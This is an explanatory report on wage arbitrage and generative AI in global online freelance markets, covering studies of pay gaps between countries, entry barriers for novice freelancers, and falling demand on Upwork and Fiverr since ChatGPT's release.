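# Wage Arbitrage and AI-Generated Work in Global Online Freelance Markets

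## How online freelance markets work and why pay differs between countries

An online freelance platform is a website, such as Upwork, Fiverr or Freelancer.com, where buyers hire workers for remote jobs and pay them through the site. Buyers include large firms and individuals with small budgets, and the jobs range from data entry to web development and contract law. Most buyers are in rich countries and most workers are elsewhere, so the fee for a job can equal an afternoon's pay for one applicant and a week's pay for another.

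Generative AI, software that produces text, code or images on request, reached this market in earnest after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Buyers can now do some jobs themselves that they used to hire out, and freelancers can finish some jobs much faster. Buyers often cannot tell whether a person or a program made the work they receive. Economists have measured the changes in jobs and pay in some detail, but freelancers' undisclosed use of AI is much harder to observe, and there is little direct evidence on how it varies between countries.

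*Working without Borders*, a World Bank report (Datta and Chen 2023), estimates that there are between 154 million and 435 million online gig workers, or 4.4 to 12.5 percent of the global labour force. The range is wide because the report uses two methods. Web scraping and website traffic gave a count of 154 million registered workers. A web survey in 17 countries gave an estimate of 132.5 million people with gig work as their main job, or 435 million including those who do it on the side or occasionally. Both counts include microtasks (very small pieces of online work that need little skill), so the upper figure is a poor guide to how many people compete for jobs on a site like Upwork. The report also lists 545 platforms, almost three-quarters of them regional or local. Low- and middle-income countries (those below the World Bank's high-income threshold) account for 40 percent of traffic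 to the platforms.

On the big global sites, employers and workers are more sharply divided by country. *The International Price of Remote Work* (Brinatti, Cavallo and colleagues, 2023) uses public profiles from one of the largest. Of its employers, 75 percent were in the United States, Australia, the United Kingdom or Canada, with 53 percent in the United States alone. More than 60 percent of the workers lived in India, the United States, the Philippines, Pakistan or Ukraine. In 87 percent of the jobs, worker and employer lived in different countries.

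### One job from posting to rating

Suppose a shop owner in Texas wants 300 product descriptions translated into Spanish. The owner writes a job post and chooses between an hourly contract and a fixed price. On Upwork, the post should state the scope, deadline, required skills and budget. Freelancers can also see some of the buyer's record, and Upwork warns them about buyers who have an unverified payment method, or who have several open jobs but have spent no money. Freelancers still have to guess whether the buyer seriously intends to hire anyone.

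Interested freelancers submit a written proposal with a price, called a bid. Upwork charges for applications in tokens called Connects. On the large platform studied in *Beliefs, Reputation, and Barriers to Entry in Online Labor Markets* (Ahmed, Tirmazee and Wu, 2025), applying typically cost $1.20 to $1.65. A proposal also contains a cover letter, answers to the buyer's screening questions and, optionally, samples of earlier work. Upwork's AI assistant, Uma, offers tips on the letter, drafts entire proposals for some freelancers, and for some posts conducts a video interview in place of the letter. A well-made proposal used to signal ability that buyers could not observe directly, because it took effort to write, and AI drafting reduces that effort.

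Applicants see little of one another's bids. On the platform in the Ahmed study, only the employer can see them. Upwork sells a membership, Freelancer Plus, that shows the average competing bid.

Ahmed and colleagues counted an average of 64 applications per vacancy for data-entry jobs. For each applicant, the list on Upwork shows a name, a photograph, badges, an hourly rate, a Job Success Score that sums up past contracts, and the first few sentences of the letter. According to Upwork's *Review job proposals*, the buyer can then open the full profile, message the applicant, make a shortlist, hire or decline. The buyer and applicant can negotiate the price but rarely do. The buyer cannot observe an applicant's ability or how they made their samples, and must also take their identity partly on trust. The platform in the Brinatti study displayed each worker's city and country and routinely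 asked for bank statements or utility bills as proof of residence. These documents do not prove who is doing the work, however, and some people work through rented accounts registered to someone else.

Once the two sides agree on a fixed price, the buyer deposits either the full amount or the payment for the first stage before work begins. Upwork holds the deposit, which it used to call escrow and now calls project funds. The freelancer sees a "Funded" label when the money is there. Upwork will not help recover pay for a stage that the buyer never funded.

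The freelancer then submits the work through the site, and the buyer has 14 days to release all or part of the money or ask for changes. According to Upwork's *Why was money released without my approval*, a buyer who does nothing in that time is treated as having approved the work and the freelancer gets the money, though the buyer can still ask for mediation during the next 30 days. On a fixed-price job the buyer sees only the result, so the shop owner cannot know whether the 300 translated descriptions took forty hours or one. On an hourly contract, the freelancer logs time in a desktop app and the buyer can look through snapshots of the work in progress, according to an Upwork help text.

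Finally, the two sides rate each other in public. Upwork's *Leave Feedback on a Contract* describes a double-blind system in which neither side can read the other's review until both have written one or 14 days have passed, to prevent retaliatory reviews. Upwork says that only public feedback now counts toward the Job Success Score, and that a buyer's private note goes only to the freelancer. Ratings cover what a buyer is able to judge. A shop owner who reads no Spanish can confirm that a translation arrived on time and looks complete, but may well give five stars to a bad one.

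A freelancer's ratings become an asset as they accumulate. The account value is the future earnings a freelancer would lose if the platform closed the account, and it varies widely between freelancers. Workers in the Brinatti data, all of whom had earned something, had made an average of $18,667 on the platform and a median of $4,000. The bottom 5% had made $20 or less.

### Three forms of wage arbitrage

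Wage arbitrage means profiting from the gap between what the same work costs in different countries. In the simplest case, a buyer openly hires where wages are lower. How much buyers hire abroad varies by occupation. Brinatti and colleagues calculated that American buyers sent 93 percent of their spending on technical support to workers abroad, but only 24 percent of their spending on corporate law. Freelancers did all of these jobs remotely, so whether a job can be done from anywhere is evidently not the only factor. The share for corporate law is presumably lower because knowledge of American law is hard to find abroad.

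A freelancer can also profit by reselling work. For example, a freelancer might win a job at $600, pass it to a cheaper worker for $200 and keep the difference. Agencies are the visible, legitimate version of this. Upwork lets people apply as an agency, and 15 percent of the workers in the Brinatti data belonged to one. That figure only loosely indicates how common resale is, because an agency may earn its share by finding clients and vouching for its members, and because the figure leaves out anyone who passes work on without telling the buyer.

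AI has added a form of arbitrage in which a seller charges the price of human work for AI output. Suppose a $600 job takes 20 hours by hand, which comes to $30 an hour. If a language model produces the draft and the seller spends two hours checking it, the same fee comes to $300 an hour. This gain comes from the difference in cost between a person and a machine, so it does not depend on the seller's country. A freelancer in Ohio saves the same 18 hours as one in Lahore, though the fee may be worth more in one place than in the other. The saving is not deceptive in itself, but the practice becomes undisclosed AI use when a seller delivers work made wholly or largely by AI while the buyer believes a person made it.

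### Pay gaps before generative AI

The best measurements of pay across countries come from Brinatti and colleagues and predate ChatGPT. They took snapshots of the platform in January 2019 and November 2020 and kept the 100,023 workers, in 183 countries, who had a complete profile and some earnings. They also gathered job histories for 30,520 of these workers. For 348,000 jobs, they knew the employer's identity and location. All prices on the platform are in US dollars. The median worker asked for $18 an hour, and actual pay was about 2 percent below the asking rate.

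Workers in India earned, on average, a third as much as workers in the United States. Across the whole sample, the worker's country accounted for 31 percent of the variation in pay, more than experience, test scores, ratings, occupation and all other observed factors combined. The employer's country accounted for 0.04 percent.

Pay rose with national income, with an elasticity of 0.22, meaning that freelancers in a country with 10 percent more income per head than another earn roughly 2 percent more. By this estimate, freelancers in a country with a tenth of American income per head would earn about 60 percent of the American level. The platform therefore narrows the differences between countries considerably but does not remove them. Pay followed a similar pattern across American states, with an elasticity of 0.26.

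Pay gaps between countries are much wider in ordinary jobs. *Catch-Up and Come Home* (2026), a study of why software developers return to their countries of origin, uses a large survey of developers to estimate that American pay in 2022 was about eight times Indian pay. Since Americans earn about as much on the platform as off it, an Indian freelancer on a third of American pay might be making two to three times the outside wage, which is what the same person could earn per hour in the best alternative to platform work. This estimate is rough because it compares developers with freelancers of every occupation, and salaries from one year with hourly rates from another.

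Pay gaps between countries may persist in a market where everybody can apply for the same job because workers in richer countries are better in ways that a profile does not show, or because freelancers set their prices by what they could earn at home. Brinatti et al. tried several ways to distinguish these explanations. Adjusting for distance, time zones and a common language changed little. When they compared only workers hired by the same employer, the elasticity fell from 0.22 to 0.15, so a single employer still pays more to the worker from the richer country. This comparison uses only the 42 percent of observations where they knew of more than one worker per employer.

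Their strongest test uses exchange rates. If the rupee loses 10 percent of its value against the dollar, Indian translators are as skilled as before, but their local alternatives are worth less in dollars. If pay on the platform reflected only skill, their dollar rates would not change. The economists estimated from 88,399 changes in pay between one job and the next that a 10 percent fall in a currency lowers its freelancers' dollar rates by about 2 percent, so they earn about 8 percent more in their own currency. That ratio of 0.20 is close to the 0.22 found across countries, which suggests that local conditions are the main reason for the pay gap. This conclusion assumes that exchange rates move independently of workers' productivity from month to month, which is reasonable but could not be tested directly. Unobserved skill may still explain part of the gap.

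The economists have a simple model behind this. Workers choose between a local job and remote work, and buyers see workers from different countries as similar though not identical. The share of a change in local wages that passes into remote pay is then

θ / (θ + ρ)

where θ measures how readily workers move into remote work when it pays better, and ρ how readily buyers switch between countries when one becomes cheaper. A share of 0.2 implies that ρ is four times θ. If buyers came to regard workers everywhere as interchangeable, ρ would grow without limit, the share would fall to zero and a freelancer's address would cease to matter for pay. Economists call a shift of that sort commoditization: buyers treat different workers as interchangeable and choose by price. If AI makes one freelancer's output look much like another's, the model implies that the premium for living in a rich country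 shrinks. This is a prediction from the formula, and the Brinatti data end too early to test it.

Freelancers already compete across borders. When average pay in a freelancer's field changed by 1 percent, the freelancer's own rate changed by about 0.74 percent. Most of the workers live outside the United States, so events in India and the Philippines affect what American freelancers earn. Pay differs less between countries in occupations where American buyers hire abroad more often.

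Online freelance work is also linked to factors other than income. *The global polarisation of remote work* (2021) covers 1.76 million online projects from 2013 to 2020. Places with more education, better internet connections and a larger IT sector had more projects and higher hourly pay, and English-speaking countries and those with low prices were more active. These are correlations, and much of what makes a place rich also gives it good schools and fast internet.

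### The cost of getting a first job

Averages like these cover only people who have found work, and many freelancers never do. Ahmed and colleagues examined profiles of data-entry freelancers in Bangladesh, India and Pakistan and found that 44 percent had not completed a single job. Buyers want to see ratings, which newcomers cannot get until someone hires them. Economic theory suggests that newcomers should bid low, prove themselves and raise their price later, but only 17 percent of inexperienced applicants for data-entry jobs bid below the posted budget. The economists ran two field experiments to find out why so few did.

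The experiment on buyers used four freelancer profiles in Pakistan, two with no job history and two with identical records of completed, well-rated jobs. Between May and August 2025, all four applied to each of 703 real jobs. Within each pair, one profile, chosen at random, bid the full budget and the other bid 80 percent of it. Buyers opened 4.55 percent of the novices' full-price applications and 9.39 percent of their discounted ones. The discount also raised the novices' callback rate, which counts any message from the buyer, from 3.41 to 5.26 percent. The experienced profiles had the same 5.26 percent rate at full price, so in callbacks the discount made up for having no record. Bidding low raised the experienced profiles' rate only to 6.12 percent, a difference that could be chance.

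The callback rates of 3.41 and 5.26 percent represent only 24 and 37 callbacks, each from 703 applications. The evidence for the rise in views is strong. The rise in callbacks is statistically significant, but the data cannot establish that novices gain more callbacks from a low bid than veterans do. The researchers turned down every callback, as Wu explains in *Lower Prices, Lower Chances?*, a blog post about the study, so nobody knows how many would have led to jobs. Ahmed and colleagues estimate that a novice who always underbids earns $596 in the first year, compared with $297 for one who never does. The estimate assumes that every callback leads to a job, and they regard these earnings as an upper bound.

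The second experiment examined why so few newcomers bid low if low bids work. The team hired 481 novices from 37 low- and middle-income countries to enter data from scans so poor that AI tools could not do the work alone. Of these novices, 83 percent had at least a bachelor's degree, and nearly half had no offline job. They had been on the platform for 19 months on average, but 87 percent had not completed a job there. In a survey, 44 percent agreed that a client may take a new freelancer's low price as a sign of poor work.

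The researchers then told the group about another job, randomly varying the message. In the control group, 5.5 percent of applicants bid below the budget. The share rose to 20.5 percent among those who read one extra sentence saying that the employer would not judge new freelancers' quality by their price. It was 14.4 percent among those who received private feedback on their first task. Nearly all of that increase came from people who learned that they were above the median, 21 percent of whom bid low, compared with 5 percent of the rest. So newcomers avoid low bids partly because they misjudge how buyers interpret them and partly because they do not know how good they are.

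To estimate how long freelancers would need to learn by trying whether low bids hurt their chances, the team simulated 3,000 perfectly rational novices. They began undecided, alternated between full and reduced bids, and updated their beliefs after each reply or silence. Because replies are so rare, the median novice with moderately pessimistic beliefs needed 201 applications to become 80 percent sure of the truth. At $1.35 each, the fees come to $271, or 24 percent of average annual income in low-income countries. (An earlier draft and the blog post give $290 and about a quarter.) At the usual ten applications a month, 201 applications would take 20 months. The $271 excludes the hours spent on the applications, and it is a simulated figure that no freelancer in the study actually paid.

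Other platforms may differ. *Bidding for Reputation* (Cui, 2025) found that new workers on a large online labour platform bid low at first and raise their bids once they have reviews. Both findings could be right, since a bid can match the posted budget and still be lower than what an experienced worker would ask elsewhere. *(Mis)Perceptions of the Labor Market* (Deschamps, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) also found that workers and employers on one of Europe's largest freelance platforms misjudge what the other side values.

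### Difference-in-differences

Exchange rates, competitors' prices and waves of newcomers already changed freelance pay every year before ChatGPT was released in November 2022, so a fall in earnings after that date does not by itself show that AI caused it. Most studies of AI's effect address this problem with difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in an affected group with the change in a less affected group over the same period.

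Four invented numbers are enough to explain it. Suppose translators on a platform completed 10 jobs a month on average before ChatGPT and 7 after. Video editors, whose work a language model could do little of at the time, went from 8 to 7. Translators lost 3 jobs. But video editors lost 1, and ChatGPT was hardly the reason, so something else, perhaps a general drop in demand, was at work. The estimate of ChatGPT's effect is

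(7 − 10) − (7 − 8) = −3 − (−1) = −2

or 2 jobs a month lost, where a plain before-and-after comparison would have given 3. It makes no difference that translators had more jobs to begin with, since the method uses only the changes.

The calculation assumes that without ChatGPT, translators would have lost one job, as video editors did. Nobody can observe whether that is true, so researchers usually check whether the two groups followed similar trends in the months before ChatGPT's release. Similar trends make the assumption more plausible but don't prove it.

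A comparison group that AI also affects is harder to deal with. Imagine that some translators who lose work take up video editing, and the added competition leaves editors with 6 jobs instead of 7. The formula now gives −3 − (−2) = −1, half the true effect. The Brinatti study found that freelancers' rates closely followed pay in their own broad field but showed no detectable response to pay in the most remote field. A distant comparison group is therefore safer than a neighbouring one, at least for prices. Many researchers choose the groups using an AI exposure score, which measures how much of an occupation's work a language model can do or speed up.

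Qiao, Rui and Xiong (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, applied this method to several freelance markets on one platform. They found that after ChatGPT's release, work volume and earnings fell in translation and localization but rose in web development.

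## Job numbers and earnings since ChatGPT

By the spring of 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, writers on Upwork were losing work relative to other freelancers. Later studies found losses in translation, coding and design too. The estimates range from 2 to 50 percent, largely because the researchers counted different things. Most of their data end in 2023 or early 2024, when AI models were far weaker than those buyers use now. Information about the period since then comes mainly from the platforms themselves. Upwork and Fiverr both expect to earn less in 2026 than in 2025, and AI is only one of the reasons they give.

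### The first studies

Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2023), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, collected the public job histories of 92,547 Upwork freelancers who each worked in a single occupation. They totalled each person's new jobs and income for each month from January 2022 to April 2023, then compared writers, proofreaders and copy-editors with freelancers in occupations that ChatGPT seemed less likely to affect at first. They chose writing as the affected group because earlier research ranked it among the occupations most exposed to language models, and because Google searches for "GPT writing" far outnumbered searches for "GPT translation" or "GPT software development".

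After ChatGPT's release, the affected freelancers started 2 percent fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2 percent less, relative to the comparison group. The average freelancer in the sample earned $171 a month on Upwork, so the loss was small, about $9 a month. But the average freelancer started only one job every three months, so the average includes both people who depended on Upwork and many who hardly used it. Among freelancers who did get work in a given month, the number of jobs fell by 4.7 percent.

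Hui and colleagues then repeated the analysis for the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney, which appeared in the spring of 2022. Freelancers who sold images and design lost jobs and income afterwards in much the same way as writers did after ChatGPT, which makes it harder to blame the writers' losses on something peculiar to the winter of 2022–23. A strong record on the platform did not protect freelancers. The most successful ones may have lost more, especially in design, though the economists call that evidence suggestive.

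The data come from a single download of profiles in April 2023. Freelancers who had already quit and closed their accounts are missing, so the true loss was probably larger. The data also exclude what freelancers earned elsewhere.

In *Who Is AI Replacing?*, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu measured buyers' demand by counting job posts on a leading global platform. The data covered 1.4 million posts from July 2021 to July 2023, according to The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs*. The researchers grouped the posts into clusters of similar work and sorted the clusters into three types: work prone to automation (writing, software and engineering), image work (graphic design and 3D modelling), and "manual-intensive" work, little of which a language model could do (data entry, video and audio services).

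Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for automation-prone work had fallen by 21 percent relative to manual-intensive work. Posts for image work fell by 17 percent after the image generators came out. Posts fell by 30 percent for writing, 21 percent for software and web development, and 10 percent for engineering, according to The Decoder. The decline was steeper for the kinds of work that people more often searched for on Google together with ChatGPT, which supports the idea that buyers were doing the work themselves.

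The automation-prone jobs that remained were more complex and paid more, and more freelancers competed for each. The higher pay does not mean that anyone got a raise, because the average budget also goes up when buyers stop posting $50 jobs and keep posting $500 jobs.

Teutloff and colleagues divided the posts on a leading platform much more finely, into 116 skill clusters, and had GPT-4o label each cluster as replaceable by AI, complemented by it or unaffected. Demand for replaceable skills such as writing and translation fell by 20 to 50 percent relative to the trend expected without ChatGPT, with the largest drop in jobs lasting one to three weeks. Total demand on the platform still grew, but only in the other two kinds of cluster. Posts for machine-learning programming rose by 24 percent. These results depend on GPT-4o's judgement of what AI can do. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst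 and colleagues, 2025), a review that Teutloff co-wrote, also reports lower demand for writing and translation and higher demand for AI skills across studies of online platforms.

Liu and colleagues compared submarkets, or groups of similar jobs and the freelancers who bid for them, on another large platform. In text work and programming, both demand and the number of freelancers offering to do the work shrank. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026), a study of how firms replace freelance labour with AI, also reports this finding in its review of the research. Some freelancers who had been writing began to bid for programming jobs, which affects how all the other estimates should be interpreted.

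Zhu, Tyson and Hui (2025), in *The Invisible Hand*, looked for work that AI created among 1.83 million job posts on Freelancer.com from January 2022 to April 2024. Posts that mentioned a generative AI tool or skill nearly doubled after ChatGPT's release, from 15 a day to 29. About half of the ChatGPT jobs were for building ChatGPT into software, and about a quarter were for producing text or other content that people would otherwise make.

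| Study | Platform and period | Affected group and comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hui and colleagues | Upwork, January 2022 to April 2023 | Writers, proofreaders and copy-editors against less affected occupations | Jobs per freelancer down 2%, earnings down 5.2% |
| Demirci and colleagues | A leading global platform, July 2021 to July 2023 | Writing, software and engineering posts against data entry, video and audio | Posts down 21%; image work down 17% |
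| Teutloff and colleagues | A leading platform, before and after November 2022 | 116 skill clusters against their expected trend | Replaceable skills down 20–50%; machine-learning programming up 24% |
| Liu and colleagues | A large platform, before and after November 2022 | Text and programming against less exposed submarkets | Fewer jobs and fewer freelancers offering to do them |
| Zhu and colleagues | Freelancer.com, January 2022 to April 2024 | Posts mentioning generative AI against all other posts | AI posts up from 15 to 29 a day; all others down by over 700 a day |

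### Why the estimates differ

A 2 percent fall and a 21 percent fall can describe the same market if one study counts job posts and the other follows the freelancers who remain. Suppose 50 writers share 100 jobs a month, two each. After buyers start using ChatGPT, the number of jobs falls to 80 and ten writers leave, so the remaining 40 still have two jobs each. A researcher who counts posts finds a 20 percent loss, while one who follows the remaining writers finds none. Hui and colleagues could follow only people whose profiles were still up in April 2023, so their estimate is closer to the second kind.

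Posts also overstate the number of jobs, because many posts never lead to a hire. If people who used to post vague requests and hire nobody now ask a chatbot instead, posts fall but no freelancer loses income. Earnings can also fall while hiring holds steady, if buyers pay less for each job. The number of posts on Upwork fell by 19.1 percent in the first half of 2026, according to counts in *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu. Total buyer spending on Upwork fell by only 3.6 percent in the second quarter.

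The choice of comparison group matters at least as much. Demirci and colleagues counted software development among the affected occupations and found that it lost a fifth of its posts. Hui and colleagues counted only writing and editing as affected, so their comparison group includes software developers. If ChatGPT also reduced work for developers, subtracting their losses from the writers' understates the effect on writers. The manual-intensive group is a cleaner choice for 2023, though imperfect, because a language model can do some data entry.

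The Freelancer.com study shows what a comparison group can do to a number. Zhu and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT's release added 749 AI-related posts a day. Yet AI-related posts never came near that number, and rose by only about 14 a day. The rest of the estimate comes from the comparison group, which was every other post on the site. Their totals imply that the site received roughly 2,600 posts a day before ChatGPT's release and 1,900 after it. In the formula from the previous section, that gives

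(29 − 15) − (−736) ≈ 750

The 749 figure mostly measures the decline in ordinary posts. It would be the effect of ChatGPT on AI work only if AI posts would otherwise have fallen by 736 a day, which is impossible because there were only 15 a day to begin with. The plain counts are more useful, and they show that new AI jobs replaced about 2 percent of the posts that disappeared. The counts alone don't establish why the others disappeared.

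Some writers in Liu and colleagues' data switched to programming, which hides part of the harm, as with the translators who took up video editing in the earlier example. Their departure also leaves less competition for the writers who stay, which narrows the gap further. This affects earnings and jobs per freelancer much more than the number of posts, because buyers decide how many jobs to post and new bidders do not directly change that. Post counts have a different weakness, because a buyer who once ordered an article may now draft it with AI and order an edit, so article posts fall and editing posts rise for the same reason.

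Together, these problems make the 2 percent and 5 percent in the Upwork study look like low estimates of what writers lost in the first five months. Declines of 20 to 50 percent are credible for job posts in writing and translation in 2023, but they are weak evidence about income, which Qiao and colleagues found fell in translation. None of these figures represents the labour market as a whole, because a buyer on Upwork can stop ordering at any time without having to dismiss anyone, as an employer would. Among employees in Denmark, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report effects smaller than 1 percent.

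### The platforms in 2026

In *AI Trends on the World's Work Marketplace* (2025), Upwork called AI substitution "limited and transitional" and pointed to the higher pay of freelancers with AI skills. Upwork also found that freelancers in jobs with a substantial coding component earned 11 percent more for the same work than in November 2022, according to Axios' *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study* (2025). Upwork's 2025 revenue was a record $787.8 million, according to SQ Magazine's *Upwork Statistics*.

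The results for 2026 are worse. In the first quarter, Upwork's managers told investors that AI was cutting into contracts of $500 or less, Huxiu reports. Much of the work that language models do well falls in this range, such as translating a leaflet, writing product descriptions or making a small change to a website. Upwork had earlier estimated that about 10 percent of the money passing through its site was particularly exposed to automation. In August, its chief executive, Hayden Brown, said this part was shrinking faster than the company had expected.

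PYMNTS's *Upwork Navigates Cross-Currents as AI Reshapes Freelance Demand* reports that Upwork had 763,000 active buyers in the second quarter, 4 percent fewer than a year earlier. Services volume, the total that buyers spend through the company, fell by 3.6 percent to $966.4 million. Upwork lowered its 2026 revenue forecast from $760–790 million to $730–750 million, which would be 5 to 7 percent less than in 2025. Its shares fell by about a fifth in after-hours trading.

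Upwork's third quarter went better than it had forecast, but services volume fell again, to $914 million, about 5 percent less than in the second quarter (Upwork, 2026). Revenue was $186 million, or about 20.4 percent of volume, up from about 19.8 percent in the second quarter. Because this percentage rose, revenue fell more slowly than the money buyers spent, and revenue figures therefore make freelancers' earnings look better than they are.

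Larger jobs held up. The average value of a contract rose by 9 percent over the year to a new high, and the number of contracts worth $100,000 or more rose by 7 percent. Spending per active buyer rose by 8 percent to a record $5,418. Upwork attributes this to deeper business with existing buyers and a shift to higher-value work. That may be partly right, but the average would also rise if small buyers left, even if no one else spent more.

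Outside data also suggest a loss of small jobs. Huxiu reports that Vollna, which tracks freelance job posts, looked at more than 2.2 million Upwork posts from 2025 and found declines in 11 of 12 main categories. Writing posts fell by 32 percent, IT and networking by 27 percent and translation by 20 percent. In the first half of 2026, entry-level posts fell by 29.3 percent, compared with 19.1 percent for all posts.

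Fiverr has had a similar year. Its second-quarter revenue was $97.8 million, about $2 million less than analysts had expected, according to Edgeman's *Fiverr International (NYSE:FVRR) Releases Quarterly Earnings Results, Misses Expectations By $0.02 EPS* (2026). The company also cut its forecast for the year and said it would concentrate on more complex projects, Globes reported in *Fiverr cuts guidance as AI bites* (2026). Third-quarter revenue was $90.9 million, above the company's July forecast. Edgeman's *Fiverr International Q3 Earnings Call Highlights* (2026) credits the services business and cost control for the result, and adds that the marketplace is still short of visitors. Fiverr then raised its annual forecast but still expects revenue to shrink in 2026, according to Haviv Waldhorn (2026) in the Hebrew edition of Globes. Investors valued the company at less than the cash it held.

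### Work that asks for AI

AI has also brought in new orders. On Upwork, spending on AI-related work was up more than 22 percent in the second quarter, to an annual rate of about $330 million. For the third quarter, Upwork reported growth of 55 percent, to $112 million for the quarter. The two figures are probably not comparable, because the second counts work by "AI-skilled talent", which may include ordinary jobs done by people who list AI among their skills. Even by the second measure, this work makes up only 12 percent of volume.

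Contracts for generative AI and creative production grew by 90 percent over the year, but the average contract paid 13 percent less, according to Upwork figures in Allwork.Space's *Skilled Freelancing Jumps 36% as AI Rewards Expertise Over Routine Work* (2026) and Huxiu. Total spending on these contracts therefore rose by about 65 percent, but freelancers had to complete more of them to earn the same.

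The fullest recent evidence on pay comes from *Work at the Frontier*, a report that OpenAI and Upwork published on 10 November 2026. Its main finding is that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. Both companies have a commercial interest in the subject, because OpenAI sells software that some buyers use in place of freelancers, and Upwork needs investors and freelancers to believe that AI brings in work.

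*Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (Makhana Mornings, 2026) compares AI-related posts on Upwork with other posts in the same subcategory and month, using data through April 2026. Fixed-price budgets were about 52 percent higher for the AI-related posts, but the hourly rates that buyers offered were only 1.5 percent higher. Freelancers on AI-related hourly contracts logged about 41 percent more hours in the first 90 days. The budget and hours figures come from different sets of contracts, so dividing one by the other does not give an hourly rate. Still, the results suggest that AI projects pay more mainly because they are bigger.

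This makes Upwork's earlier claims about pay look high. In 2025 the company advertised an hourly premium of more than 40 percent for freelancers doing AI-related work, and its 2026 workforce index put the hourly advantage of freelancers who use AI at 34 percent. Neither figure seems to compare similar jobs. AI-related work includes a lot of software development, which pays more than data entry with or without AI, and the gap in offered rates nearly vanishes within a subcategory. Some real premium could remain, because the earlier figures describe what freelancers earned and the new one describes what buyers offered. Zhu and colleagues' finding that AI posts on Freelancer.com had minimum budgets 1.42 times as high as other posts has the same weakness, because it does not adjust for the type of job.

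All these comparisons depend on buyers saying that they want AI. PYMNTS reports that nearly half of freelancers in a recent Upwork survey said their latest project involved AI, but only 16 percent of job posts mentioned it. Brown attributes this gap to buyers now taking the use of AI for granted. The "other" posts in the joint report therefore include many jobs that freelancers do with AI, and the difference between the two groups reflects what buyers wrote more than how freelancers did the work.

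### AI, weak hiring and lost search traffic

Upwork blames its poor year on buyers automating simple work, a weak labour market and fewer visitors from Google. StockStory's *5 Insightful Analyst Questions From Upwork's Q2 Earnings Call* (2026) likewise treats automation and changes to search as separate pressures on the number of buyers.

Companies were cautious about hiring. In December 2025, fewer than one in three business leaders in Upwork's monthly survey called economic conditions favourable, according to HRTechFeed's *Upwork December Monthly Hiring Report*. But the labour market was already sluggish in the third quarter of 2025, and Upwork's volume still grew by 2 percent, as PYMNTS's *Upwork news and trends* reported at the time. Weak hiring alone therefore does not explain the later fall well, unless hiring got much worse in between. Upwork's reduced forecast also assumes that automation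 will speed up, but it assumes only that the labour market will not improve.

A weak job market can hurt freelancers even if buyers behave as before. In a survey of 2,400 skilled knowledge workers in the United States, published in July, Upwork (2026) found that the share who freelance rose from 28 to 38 percent in one year. Upwork presents this as a sign that freelancing is thriving, but some of these people may be freelancing because they couldn't find a permanent job. Either way, if many of them look for work on the same sites, more people are bidding for fewer posts, and earnings per freelancer would fall even if AI had no effect on demand.

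The effect of lost search traffic is harder to separate from the effect of AI because AI is partly responsible for the loss. Upwork used to gain many new buyers through "unbranded" searches, in which someone types "logo designer" without naming a company. Changes to Google have reduced these referrals, and more people now ask AI assistants instead. Brown told analysts in August that the effect had not stabilized, and Fiverr expects the pressure to last into 2027. Upwork's accounts show the same missing buyer whether someone hires a designer through another website on an assistant's recommendation or has the assistant make the logo, which eliminates the freelance job.

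Both companies are trying to recover these buyers. Upwork added $5 million to $10 million to its marketing budget for the second half of the year. In August it launched a connection that lets AI assistants post jobs and search for freelancers. Work started that way more than doubled in October, but Upwork gave no dollar amount, and large growth rates are easy to reach two months after a launch.

Upwork's numbers allow a rough check on how much of its decline automation could explain. Volume in the second quarter was about $36 million lower than a year earlier, even though AI-related work grew by about $15 million, so all other work fell by about $51 million. Upwork considered 10 percent of its volume, about $100 million a quarter, most exposed to automation. For automation of that work alone to account for the decline, the work would have had to lose half its value in a year, which is possible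 for very small jobs but steep. It seems more likely that AI is also taking work Upwork had thought safe, or that weak hiring and lost search traffic explain a good part of the drop.

Difference-in-differences could separate AI from the other two causes only if those causes affected all categories of work about equally, which is doubtful in 2026. Buyers who arrive through an unbranded search are probably more likely to want a cheap logo or translation than a six-month software project, so lost search traffic most reduces demand for the same small jobs that AI can do. The declines in Vollna's 2025 counts also don't consistently match exposure to AI. IT and networking lost a larger share of posts than translation, which is one of the tasks language models do best.

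## Who gained and who lost, by price, skill and country

Freelancers' losses since ChatGPT's release have been uneven. In the kinds of work that language models do best, a strong record now seems to bring Upwork freelancers less extra work than it did, and since 2025 cheaper freelancers appear to have gained relative to more expensive ones. There is little evidence that this has helped freelancers in low- and middle-income countries, although they charge less. Non-native speakers of English lost slightly less than native speakers in 2023, but some freelancers in Bangladesh describe falling prices, and the fees Upwork collected from Indian freelancers fell in 2025.

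### Commoditization and automation

Both automation and commoditization can lower pay. With automation, a machine takes over a task and the worker loses it. With commoditization, a person still does the job, but it matters less which person. Fukui, Nakamura and Steinsson (2026), in *The Commoditization of Labor*, model a job as a bundle of tasks. Some depend on the worker's know-how, and the firm has standardized the rest so that anyone can do them equally well. The output of the job is

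A = z^s × ω^(1−s)

where z is the quality of the firm's technology, ω is the worker's know-how and s is the share of tasks that the firm has standardized. Suppose one worker has four times the know-how of another. If the firm has standardized nothing, the better worker produces four times as much. If it has standardized half the tasks, the better worker produces twice as much, and at 90 percent only 15 percent more.

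Firms then become less choosy. Because they can fill a vacancy with almost anyone, they can offer lower pay even as productivity rises. The economists had in mind fast-food restaurants and warehouses, where a firm has a lasting position to fill. Their account of bargaining power applies less well to Upwork, where a buyer usually has only a single job. But the formula still makes sense there. If ChatGPT writes most of a product description, a gifted copywriter and an ordinary one will deliver similar texts, and a buyer who knows this has little reason to pay extra for the gifted one.

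### What predicts who gets hired on Upwork

Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, looked for this effect in Upwork's hiring records. In March 2026 they collected all 201,857 profiles they could find by searching the site. They kept the 49,610 freelancers who had started at least one contract in 2022 and whose profile gave a field of work. These freelancers had 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. The contracts were very unevenly spread, and just over half of all freelancer-quarters had no new contract.

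Siddiq and Zhang divided what a buyer sees on a profile into four blocks: self-presentation (title, description, skill tags and country), credentials (education, past employment and portfolio), reputation (earlier contracts, ratings, written reviews and badges) and the posted hourly rate. They treat the first three as signals of human capital, the knowledge and experience that make a worker productive.

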